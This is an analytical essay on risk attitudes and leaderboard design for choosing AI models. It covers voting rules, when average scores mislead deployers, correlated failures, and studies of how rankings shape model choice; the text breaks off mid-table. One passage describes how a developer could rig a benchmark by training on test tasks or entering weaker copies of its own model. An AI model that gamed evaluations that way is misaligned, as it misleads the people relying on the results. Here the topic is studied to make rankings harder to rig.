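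*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such lotteries can serve some users badly. With LMArena's votes pooled, the lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though preferences varied with the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that divided users most, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time.

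Their robust lottery instead maximises the lowest win rate across the groups. In one comparison, it divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, the lottery raised the win rate for the worst-served group and modestly lowered it for the best-served groups.

"Worst case" here means the worst-served group of users, not a model's worst answers, so the method accounts for differences in tastes and tasks, but not in attitudes to risk.

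If the groups were instead defined by risk attitude, with one preferring A and the other B, the robust lottery would choose each model half the time. If it drew again for every task, the evaluator with a = 0.3 would value the mixture at 6.26, between 5.77 for B and 6.84 for A, because the mixture would still score zero on 5% of tasks. The lottery is a compromise between the groups, and each would still prefer its own favourite.

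### Leaderboards that represent minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a ranked list but judge its top k models as a group. They call the group locally stable if, for every excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k models in the group.

In the researchers' example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley–Terry rating puts a, b and c on top. The top three are unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. They also construct a second population with the same pairwise vote totals, in which every user's favourite is among a, b and c. The two cases can't be distinguished from the totals alone, so their method collects several comparisons from each user.

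The experiment used simulated users based on LMArena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When users within a category had similar preferences, the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five places, while both new methods were stable at every list length. The experiment covers disagreement about uses and tastes, not risk, although the definition of stability would apply to any reason for preferring a model.

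For the four models in the running example, a leaderboard would only need to list two. Every evaluator with exponential utility and a ≥ 0 has either A or B as a favourite, so showing both would serve those evaluators better than choosing one by vote.

### Which rules are easiest to rig?

Developers also have an interest in the choice of rule. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first. They assumed the training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. The table shows the median number across all the models on each benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

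| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A weak model can gain a lot under the mean by getting perfect scores on a few of its worst tasks, while under the mean win rate it has to overtake its rivals on many tasks. The mean win rate's advantage is less clear for models already near the top, which have the most to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by cheating on five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the mean.

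The analysis treats tasks as voters and does not consider evaluators' attitudes to risk. It also covers only one kind of rigging. The mean win rate resists training on the test better than the other rules, but a developer can still rig it by entering a weaker copy of its own model. In 2025, HELM's developers used mean score instead of mean win rate for a new leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which models take part.

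## When is the average score enough?

The best argument for ranking models by their mean score is that repeated use might remove evaluators' reason to disagree, because a deployer who runs a model thousands of times collects many good results for each bad one. Voting and averaging, by contrast, settle the disagreement by overriding some evaluators.

Suppose a deployer gives a model 100 independent tasks and cares only about the total score. B's expected total is 750 and A's is 700. The variance of a single score is 7.05 for B and 1.00 for A. Variances of independent scores add, so the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √(100 × 8.05), or about 28. By the normal approximation, B has about a 96% chance of finishing ahead. Over 1,000 tasks, B's expected lead grows to 500 while the standard deviation grows only to about 90, so A finishes ahead less than once in ten million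 runs.

B still scores zero on about one task in ten. The argument depends on outcomes adding up, so that points gained on other tasks make up for the zeros.

### Caution about totals

An evaluator can be cautious about the total instead of each score. The table applies three cautious rules from earlier sections to one task and to 100 independent tasks.

| Rule | A, one task | B, one task | A, 100 tasks | B, 100 tasks |
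|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 | 7.50 | 700 | 750 |
| CVaR at 10% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 682 | 701 |
| Rank-dependent value, f(p) = p² | 6.46 | 6.39 | 694 | 735 |
| Certainty equivalent, a = 0.3 | 6.84 | 5.77 | 684 | 577 |

The CVaR and rank-dependent evaluators switch from A to B. An evaluator who looks only at the worst 1% of hundred-task runs would rate the models about equally. The exponential evaluator never switches, however many tasks there are. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent tasks add, so the switch point for the total is the same as for a single task, a = 0.126.

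In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would lose money on the series only if he won fewer than 34 tosses, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nonetheless thought the answer irrational. If someone would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series, they would want to skip the last bet whatever had happened before it. They would therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

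Using B instead of A on one task is a bet of this kind. Exponential utility keeps risk aversion constant, so the evaluator with a = 0.3 refuses the bet whatever the total score so far, and therefore also refuses to take it 100 times.

But few deployers would be this cautious about a total score. With a total of about 700 points, this evaluator would reject a gamble with equal chances of losing 3 points and gaining a million. A value of 0.3 represents fairly ordinary caution when applied to one task, but extreme caution when applied to the sum of 100 task scores.

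Samuelson also said his colleague should have asked for 100 bets, each risking $1 to win $2, which would have divided the risk instead of adding to it. The same applies to a deployer who cares about the average score per task, because each task matters less as the number of tasks grows. If the evaluator with a = 0.3 judges the average of n tasks, the risk aversion per point of total score is 0.3/n. With three or more tasks, this is below 0.126 and the evaluator prefers B. A company that splits a fixed contract into more pieces divides its risk in this way, while one that takes on more contracts of the same size adds risks.

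Samuelson warned in a footnote that his theorem does not cover people who would accept the bet if they were richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, replied that an expected-utility maximiser can consistently refuse a single good bet but accept a long series of them. The conditions for this are restrictive. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studied people who become less risk-averse as they get richer, as economists usually assume, and found that many of them need more wealth to accept more bets. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven, partly because eleven losses would cost $1,100.

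Exponential utility has a practical merit for organisations whose departments choose their models separately, for independent work, but which care about the combined result. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, all departments must use the same rule to guarantee that no other set of choices would first-order dominate their combined result. That rule must be an exponential certainty equivalent or a weighted average of several, with the mean and the worst score as limiting cases. Ranking by mean meets this requirement.

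Philosophers disagree about how much the prospect of many choices over time should limit an agent's caution. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational agents judge whole courses of action, and that agents who follow Buchak's rank-dependent theory would then choose almost as expected utility recommends. The rank-dependent row of the table shows this effect. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow risk aversion. *Exceeding Expectations* reports a general consensus that long-run arguments for maximising expected value fail, partly because they assume an infinite series of choices, which nobody faces. That objection matters less to a deployer who knows roughly how many tasks to expect and can calculate for that number.

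### Outcomes that do not add up

A project may consist of ten tasks and be only as good as the weakest one. The expected lowest score in ten independent tasks is 5.4 for A and 2.3 for B, so a deployer with such projects should prefer A despite its lower mean.

Some failures are too severe for any number of good results to offset. If a score of zero meant that the model had deleted the deployer's only customer database, B would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 tasks without doing so. Even a model that fails irreversibly on only one task in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 tasks. Repetition makes the total score more predictable relative to its size, but it also makes at least one disaster more likely. Samuelson noted that a run of bad luck can bankrupt even a casino with the odds in its favour.

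Whether scores can be added up also depends on who receives the outcomes. A hospital that uses a model for 10,000 questions may care about the total, but a patient who asks one question gets only one answer, which may score well or badly. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that considering choices individually and in aggregate can lead to different recommendations whenever there is risk. Good answers to other patients do not compensate a patient whose answer scores zero. If the hospital wants to act on that patient's behalf, the single-task comparison is the relevant one, however often the hospital uses the model.

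### Failures that arrive together

Suppose B's zeros all come from one hidden fault, such as a file format it misreads. The fault affects 10% of deployers, and for them B scores zero on every task. B's mean across deployers is still 7.5, but it beats A for only about 90% of them, whether they run 100 tasks or a million, because the fault affects either all of a deployer's tasks or none.

Partial correlation between task scores also limits how much repetition can reduce the variation in a model's average, as it does for repeated attempts at one prompt. If the scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1, the average over even a very long series varies at least as much as the average over 10 independent tasks. The standard deviation of B's average then never falls below 2.66/√10, or 0.84, which is more than B's half-point lead over A.

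A model's repeated answers to the same question can share most of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured each error in orders of magnitude. Two answers by the same model to the same question had errors with a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers with no systematic error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When the copies saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers fell by 93% but the shared error hardly changed.

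These were small models with reasoning turned off, so the figures may not hold for the best current ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about errors on unrelated questions, where shared errors about one question would not carry over to the next. It does suggest that deployers should count the number of different tasks rather than the number of uses. If customers keep asking a chatbot the same 50 questions, errors may average out little better over 10,000 conversations than over 50.

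Failures in code cluster where they are most damaging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by language models tended to fail on the same inputs, especially when the same model wrote them. The correlation was higher on unusual inputs, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

A deployer who adds a second model to offset the first one's failures gets less protection if the two make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

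When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Even the pairwise figures can understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of the time, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right.

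Combining models can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote of three program versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The gain depends on finding models that fail on different tasks, so a deployer has to measure how much their failures overlap.

### Risks the deployer already has

Second-order dominance on one task carries over to any number of independent tasks. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) note in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that adding the same independent risk to two options preserves first- and second-order dominance. With two tasks, using A for both is at least as good as using A for one and D for the other, because the task that uses A in either case acts as independent noise. The same reasoning shows that the mixed choice is at least as good as using D for both. Over 100 tasks, every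 evaluator who is not risk-seeking should therefore still prefer A to D or be indifferent, even though the means are equal.

Repetition alone cannot make B dominate A, because B's total over n tasks has a 1 in 10ⁿ chance of being zero, while A's is always at least 5n. But background risk, meaning uncertainty that the deployer faces whichever model they choose, can create dominance. Pomatto and colleagues proved that if X has a higher mean than Y, there is always some independent background risk that, when added to both, makes X's total first-order dominate Y's.

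The required background risk can be moderate. In one of their examples, a bet wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. Taking the bet first-order dominates refusing it against a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525, which is comparable to the risks people face from unemployment or changes in house prices.

We can calculate the answer for A and B when the background risk has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with tails that shrink exponentially. If the distribution has scale r, the probability of ending below some very low level is proportional to the mean of exp(−score/r). An exponential evaluator with a = 1/r minimizes this same quantity, so B has the lower probability when 1/r is below 0.126. The far lower tail is the strictest test of dominance, so a background risk with r = 8 (a standard deviation of about 11 points) is enough for B to first-order dominate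 A, on one task or any number of independent ones.

The effect of a background risk depends on the shape of its tails as well as their size. A normally distributed risk would never change the preference of the evaluator with a = 0.3, because its tails are too thin. With the Laplace risk, that evaluator's expected utility is minus infinity for both models, so the evaluator no longer prefers A.

This result supports using the mean when the deployer already faces risks that are independent of the model's failures and much worse than any harm the model could cause. A small firm exposed to recessions and lawsuits may be in that position when it chooses a model to write product descriptions. The result doesn't support using the mean if a model failure is the worst thing that could happen, or if the model is more likely to fail when the business is already in trouble.

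### What a higher mean establishes

In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) considers the objection that practitioners care only about average performance. Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, and that choosing the model with the highest average is reasonable for many applications, but denies that a higher average shows a model is superior. For example, someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its average MMLU score might get a model that is weak at chemistry.

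Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and counted a comparison as fragile if the model with the higher mean failed any of three tests. The model had to lead by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the difference between the models' scores across tasks, win on more than 60% of tasks, and keep its lead no matter which 20% of tasks were removed. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark. Models failed these tests at about the same rate when Oh used fewer MMLU subjects, down to seven. Oh therefore argues that adding similar tasks does not solve the problem.

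The first two tests matter less to a deployer who will add up many results. With independent scores, B's lead over A is only 0.18 standard deviations, which fails the first test, but over n tasks that figure grows by a factor of √n, so B almost always has the higher total over 1,000 tasks. A model can also lose on most tasks and still have the higher total. The third test matters more, because a lead that depends on a few benchmark tasks may vanish in a deployer's own work.

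So both sides of the exchange can be right. A deployer with many independent, additive tasks like those in the benchmark can rely on the average ranking, but saying that a model ranks first on average is a narrower claim than saying it is better.

### Conditions to check

Before relying on the mean, a deployer can check four things:

1. **Can good results pay for the worst failure?** The deployer should put a cost on that failure and ask who would bear it. If nothing could compensate for it, its frequency matters more than the mean. Even after a test of 1,000 tasks without a failure, 10,000 uses could bring about 30.
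2. **Are there enough different tasks?** For a 99% chance that the model with the higher mean also has the higher total, the number of independent tasks should be at least 5.4 times the variance of the difference in scores, divided by the square of the lead. For A and B this is about 175. If the lead is itself uncertain, a cautious deployer can use the lower end of its confidence interval.
3. **Do failures cluster?** The deployer can divide past results into batches, by week or by customer, and see how much the totals vary. If B's scores were independent, its totals over 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 27. A figure of 88 would imply an average correlation of about 0.1. Past batches cannot reveal a shared fault that has not yet appeared, and an update can introduce one, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again after every update.
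4. **Would a backup model help?** The deployer can run both models on one set of graded tasks and count how often they fail together. Chen shows how to turn that count into an upper limit on what any vote or routing system could gain, before anyone builds it.

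## What evidence shows that single rankings mislead deployers?

Single rankings mislead deployers in a way that matters only if three things are true: the order of models changes when someone weighs bad outcomes differently, deployers choose by rank, and the models they choose serve them worse than other available models would. There is good evidence that the order changes, though often only slightly. There is little evidence that deployers follow rankings, and none of the studies cited here measures what a deployer lost by doing so.

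### Average harm and worst-case harm

*SHARP* is the most direct test of whether the order of the models changes, because it compares two summaries of the same responses. It covers 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Its three AI judges rated every response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated their own responses. A response's total harm is the sum of −ln(1 − rating) over the four ratings, so a rating of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a rating of 0.99 adds 4.6.

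| Model | Mean harm | Mean harm, worst 5% of prompts | 95% interval for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95–5.61 |
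| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

Of the 55 model pairs, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places between the two measures. Even that swap is doubtful, because their 95% intervals for mean harm are almost the same (0.39 to 0.52 and 0.40 to 0.52). The researchers give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a decision that flips when worst cases count, but those models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

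The researchers' claim that worst-case harm separates the models much more than mean harm does is true only in absolute terms. Mean harm separates them more in proportion, since the most harmful model has about 14 times the mean harm of the least harmful one but only 5 times the worst-case harm.

The two orders agree partly because the mean already includes the worst cases. The worst 5% of prompts account for 0.084 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall mean of 0.158, which is more than half, and for about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's mean. The logarithmic scale strengthens this effect because it gives severe harm a lot of weight.

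A bootstrap with 10,000 resamples showed a clear difference in worst-case harm for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. The other 11 pairs are unresolved, so among these models, more pairs are unranked because there is too little data than because average and worst-case harm conflict.

However, *SHARP* measures only harm, so a model that refuses to answer will tend to do well on both measures. The study therefore leaves out the trade-off between usefulness and rare failures that usually divides evaluators.

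### When a wrong action costs more than no action

Tests of models that carry out tasks record both successes and damaging failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The model talks to a simulated user and can change records in its own copy of a database. Programs then check whether the model changed the right records and no others. Fourteen off-the-shelf models each attempted every task 20 times.

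The researchers sorted each model's failures by type. In the type they call a wrong state update, the model changed a record but left it in a state that didn't meet the task's requirements, for example by editing the wrong customer's order. Multiplying this type's share of failures by the model's failure rate gives the share of all attempts that ended in a wrong update. The last column of the table applies an invented penalty, in which a wrong update subtracts ten times what a success adds and other failures subtract nothing.

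| Model | Success, % of attempts | Wrong update, % of attempts | Success − 10 × wrong updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 0.67 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 2.88 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 1.75 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 3.63 | 22.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 0.79 | 50.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 3.50 | 22.4 |

GPT-5.4's success rate is 7 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, a lead of about 2.7 standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent. But Astra is the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 3.4. With a penalty of 10, Astra rises from fifth to second among these six models, and GPT-5.4 drops from second to fourth.

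Claude Opus 5 remains the top choice because it has both the most successes and the fewest wrong updates of all 14 models, so a deployer who can use any of them loses nothing by choosing it. But a deployer limited to OpenAI's models who chose by average success would pick GPT-5.4 and, with a penalty of 10, end up about 14 points worse off than with Astra.

The figures for wrong updates are less certain than the success rates because the researchers used fixed rules to assign each failed attempt a single type. The largest type, errors in using tools, includes cases where the model carried on as if a failed action had worked, and some of those may also have done damage.

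### Average success and success every time

Thinkingbox also shows a large reversal between average success and success on all 20 attempts at a task.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

Sol's lead on average success is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the two models may really be tied there. Astra's 25-point lead on the other measure is far too large to be noise.

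Whether a cautious deployer should choose Astra depends on how they will use it. On the tasks where it doesn't succeed every time, Astra succeeds on only about 21% of attempts, compared with about 51% for Sol. As on any pass/fail test, a deployer needs only the average success rate if they send each task once and all failures are equally bad for them.

If p is the chance of success on a given task, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰. This is a convex function of p, so it favours a model that always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. Such a model suits a deployer who can find out in advance which tasks it handles. For example, a company could try every workflow 20 times and automate only those with a perfect record. It would automate about 47% of them with Astra and 22% with Sol. The ranking reverses because the company uses the models differently, as it does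 for someone who asks for several answers and keeps the best.

On another test, requiring repeated success seems to have widened the gaps between models more than it changed their order. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software. Average success rates spanned 20.5 points, while the share of tasks completed on all five attempts spanned 43.9 points, from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models lost 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five attempts had to succeed, but GPT-5.4 mini lost 26.3. Because every model completed nearly every task at least once in five attempts, the researchers conclude that the leaderboard already ranks models mostly by consistency.

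### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, summarises each model by the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Both come from a curve fitted to over a hundred software tasks.

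The two horizons can rank models differently. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so a model with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of h has an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8, while another has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are about 42 and 45 minutes, so the second model ranks higher at 80% despite ranking lower at 50%.

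METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, but those trends describe growth from one generation of models to the next. Two models released at about the same time could still swap places, and the measurements are too rough to show whether they do. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explained that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, but that a lead of 10% or 20% still means little. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. These measurements could not detect a swap as small as the one in the example.

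A time horizon also mixes tasks a model always completes with tasks it never does. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Cautious deployers might be more interested in a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

### Rankings that barely move

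Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest counter-evidence in *FinTrace*. They gave 13 models 800 financial questions and access to 247 data tools, then scored the results on nine metrics, including tool choice, the logic of the steps and the quality of the final answer. The overall score is the plain average of the nine.

The researchers recalculated the ranking after dropping each metric in turn, after giving groups of metrics equal weight, and after replacing the mean of the nine metrics with the median. Each version changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models, and the top three were always Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Replacing the AI judge with one from a different developer changed the order of two pairs.

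The ranking is stable partly because the models' overall scores vary widely, from 0.41 to 0.79. When the researchers changed the groups' weights or used the median, the only two models that swapped places were Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, whose original scores differed by just 0.004.

Larger changes to the weights change the ranking more. Some deployers see only the final answer and don't care how the model reached it. If we average only the two metrics for the final answer, correctness and overall quality, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tie for first and OSS-120B rises from eleventh to seventh.

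None of these checks addresses attitudes to risk. Each metric is an average over the 800 questions, which hides a model's rare bad answers before any reweighting begins. Cao and colleagues observe that GPT-5.4's scores vary notably little from one question to the next, while some of Claude Opus 4.6's scores fall below 0.5. A sufficiently risk-averse evaluator might therefore prefer GPT-5.4, ranked third, to Claude Opus 4.6, ranked first. The researchers are releasing the scores for individual questions, so anyone could test this.

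The agent leaderboards that Huang studied look less stable, since the top choice changed with the source of the labels on one benchmark and with the price of each attempt on another. But some of these choices were close. On AgentRewardBench, with each group of tasks weighted equally, experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 30.0% of tasks and GPT-4o on 27.6%, and the 95% intervals overlap widely. The AI judge that ranked GPT-4o first accepted 18% of the attempts that experts considered failures.

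Huang found that close comparisons were more often unresolved than reversed. The top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified form 45 pairs. When Huang gave each software project equal weight and required a lead of at least 2 points, five pairs had a stable winner, one pair's result depended on the weights, and 39 were unresolved. After a correction for comparing so many pairs at once, no pair had a clear winner. By contrast, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 entries on the Open Agent Leaderboard were stable, but that site publishes only totals, which can't show the uncertainty from individual tasks.

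Like *FinTrace*, Huang's study does not vary the evaluator's attitude to risk. The clearest cases where rankings change with the weight given to bad outcomes come from tests that record serious errors separately, such as Thinkingbox and UtilityBench, where the most accurate model came fourteenth. Other reversals, such as Flan-T5's fall from sixth place, have mixed causes. Voting rules also produce reversals when a new model is added, but these are unrelated to risk.

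### Do deployers choose by rank?

A misleading ranking does little damage if deployers take little notice of rankings. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. The participants, recruited through the University of Waterloo and by referral, were five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

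The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked participants to describe the last time they chose a model, whether a leaderboard had ever influenced a decision, how much their field cared about using the top-ranked model, and what they would change about evaluation. The answers suggest that leaderboards play a fairly small part:

- seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers;
- five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study;
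- five considered cost when choosing;
- three used leaderboards to narrow down the options.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. This conclusion fits poorly with their own counts, since five participants barely knew that leaderboards existed and one said they had never checked a ranking. The paper also gives conflicting counts of participants who relied on trying models themselves, seven in the text and four in a chart. One person conducted and coded all the interviews, which is normal for this kind of study but means the counts depend on that person's interpretation.

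Rankings can also influence people who don't consult them. All three language-processing researchers said reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, so the researchers may have to run highly ranked models whether or not they trust the ranking. Peers who recommend a model may also have found it on a leaderboard, but we can't tell from these interviews.

Eight researchers at or near one university are a poor guide to what companies and hospitals do. A researcher who picks an unsuitable model for an experiment can usually rerun it with another, and rarely has customers to compensate. Still, some participants wanted leaderboards to show failure rates and confidence intervals, and seven wanted prices. They recognized that a single score left out things they cared about.

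Download counts offer a little evidence about adoption. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the ten most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, on 30 September 2025. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was first with 11.6 million downloads, and the even smaller OPT-125M was second. Eight of the ten had 8 billion parameters or fewer, at a time when the leading open models had hundreds of billions.

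People clearly don't download models in order of capability, but rank may still influence their choices. A deployer may first decide what size of model they can afford and then take the highest-ranked one of that size. Downloads are also a weak measure of use, since automated software tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times, and the counts leave out models that companies offer only as a service.

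A better test would use pairs of models that are nearly tied on a leaderboard, where chance decides which one appears first. Arena's leaderboard has many such pairs. If usage rises more for the model that happens to rank higher, the ranking is probably the cause. Researchers would need usage records from a company that sells access to many models.

### Do deployers lose by it?

None of these studies tracks what a deployer lost by choosing a model by rank. The closest is *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026), a study of business forecasting that doesn't involve language models. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they compared the firm's own forecasting method with others on 67 months of data. The firm's method takes the value of work in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it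 for recent growth.

This method ranked second of 19 on forecasts for the whole market, and no other method was significantly better. It ranked 23rd of 25 on forecasts for 1,887 individual customers, and 19 methods were significantly better. When both comparisons used the same set of 19 methods and the same dates, it ranked second for the market and 17th for customers. This is probably because individual customers' ups and downs cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the market moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer moves by 32%.

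A manager who saw only the market ranking would have had no reason to change the method, although its average error on individual customers was 35% higher than the best method's. This is good evidence that a ranking that is correct for one purpose can mislead a real organisation that uses it for another. But the study measures the harm only as forecast error, and doesn't show how much money the firm lost or whether anyone relied on the market ranking.

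Islam and Mohammed also found that the firm's rule for choosing a method each month achieved 55% of the improvement over doing nothing that perfect hindsight would have allowed. A similar rule achieved about 65% on a public set of retail data. The rest isn't all avoidable loss, because nobody could have known in advance which method would be best. To measure avoidable loss, a study has to compare the deployer's choice with one they could have made using information available at the time.

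### A study that would measure the loss

Researchers could run a randomised trial with organisations that are about to choose a model.

1. **Set the costs first.** Before seeing any test results, each organisation states what a good result is worth and what each kind of failure would cost. This stops it from adjusting the costs later to justify its choice.
2. **Vary the information.** The researchers randomly assign each organisation to one of three groups. One group gets no test results, another gets a ranking by average score, and the last gets the same ranking along with the frequency of each kind of serious failure.
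3. **Run every candidate.** For several months, all the candidate models process copies of the organisation's real tasks, although it acts only on the output of the model it chose. If a task changes records, each model needs its own copy of the database, as on Thinkingbox.
4. **Grade the results blind.** Graders assess the outputs without knowing which model produced them or which group the organisation was in. The researchers then apply the costs from the first step.

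The avoidable loss is the difference in average cost between the group that saw only the ranking and the group that also saw the failure frequencies. The group with no results is included because a ranking could mislead some organisations and still be better than nothing. Since every candidate processes every task, the researchers can calculate what any other choice would have cost each organisation. All three groups could look up public leaderboards, so the researchers would have to record what else each organisation consulted.

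If the failure frequencies raised the share of organisations choosing a safer model from 30% to 50%, the trial would need about 90 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Detecting the financial effect would be harder, because most organisations would make the same choice either way. If one choice in five changes and each change saves $10,000, the average saving is only $2,000 per organisation, which ordinary differences between organisations could easily hide. Distinguishing a serious-failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% would also take about 3,000 independent tasks per model.

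Before running the trial, researchers could analyze existing results for individual tasks, which would cost less. They could choose the model with the highest average on half of a benchmark's tasks, then use the other half to measure how much worse it does than a model chosen to account for how serious failures are. They could repeat this for different levels of seriousness, and with only one developer's models or only those below a certain price, since many deployers can't choose freely from the whole list. The results would show which deployers could lose enough by relying on the average to be worth recruiting for the trial.

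## How should incomparable models be reported?

Whatever such a trial found, a leaderboard would still need a way to show two models that evaluators rank differently. Leaderboards often give such models the same rank or tier, which readers can interpret in three ways.

| Statement | What is true | What more test results would do | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Every evaluator in the class is indifferent, or nearly so | Confirm the tie | Choose on price or speed |
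| Unresolved | One model may be better, but the data don't show which | Probably settle the order | Test more, or accept the uncertainty |
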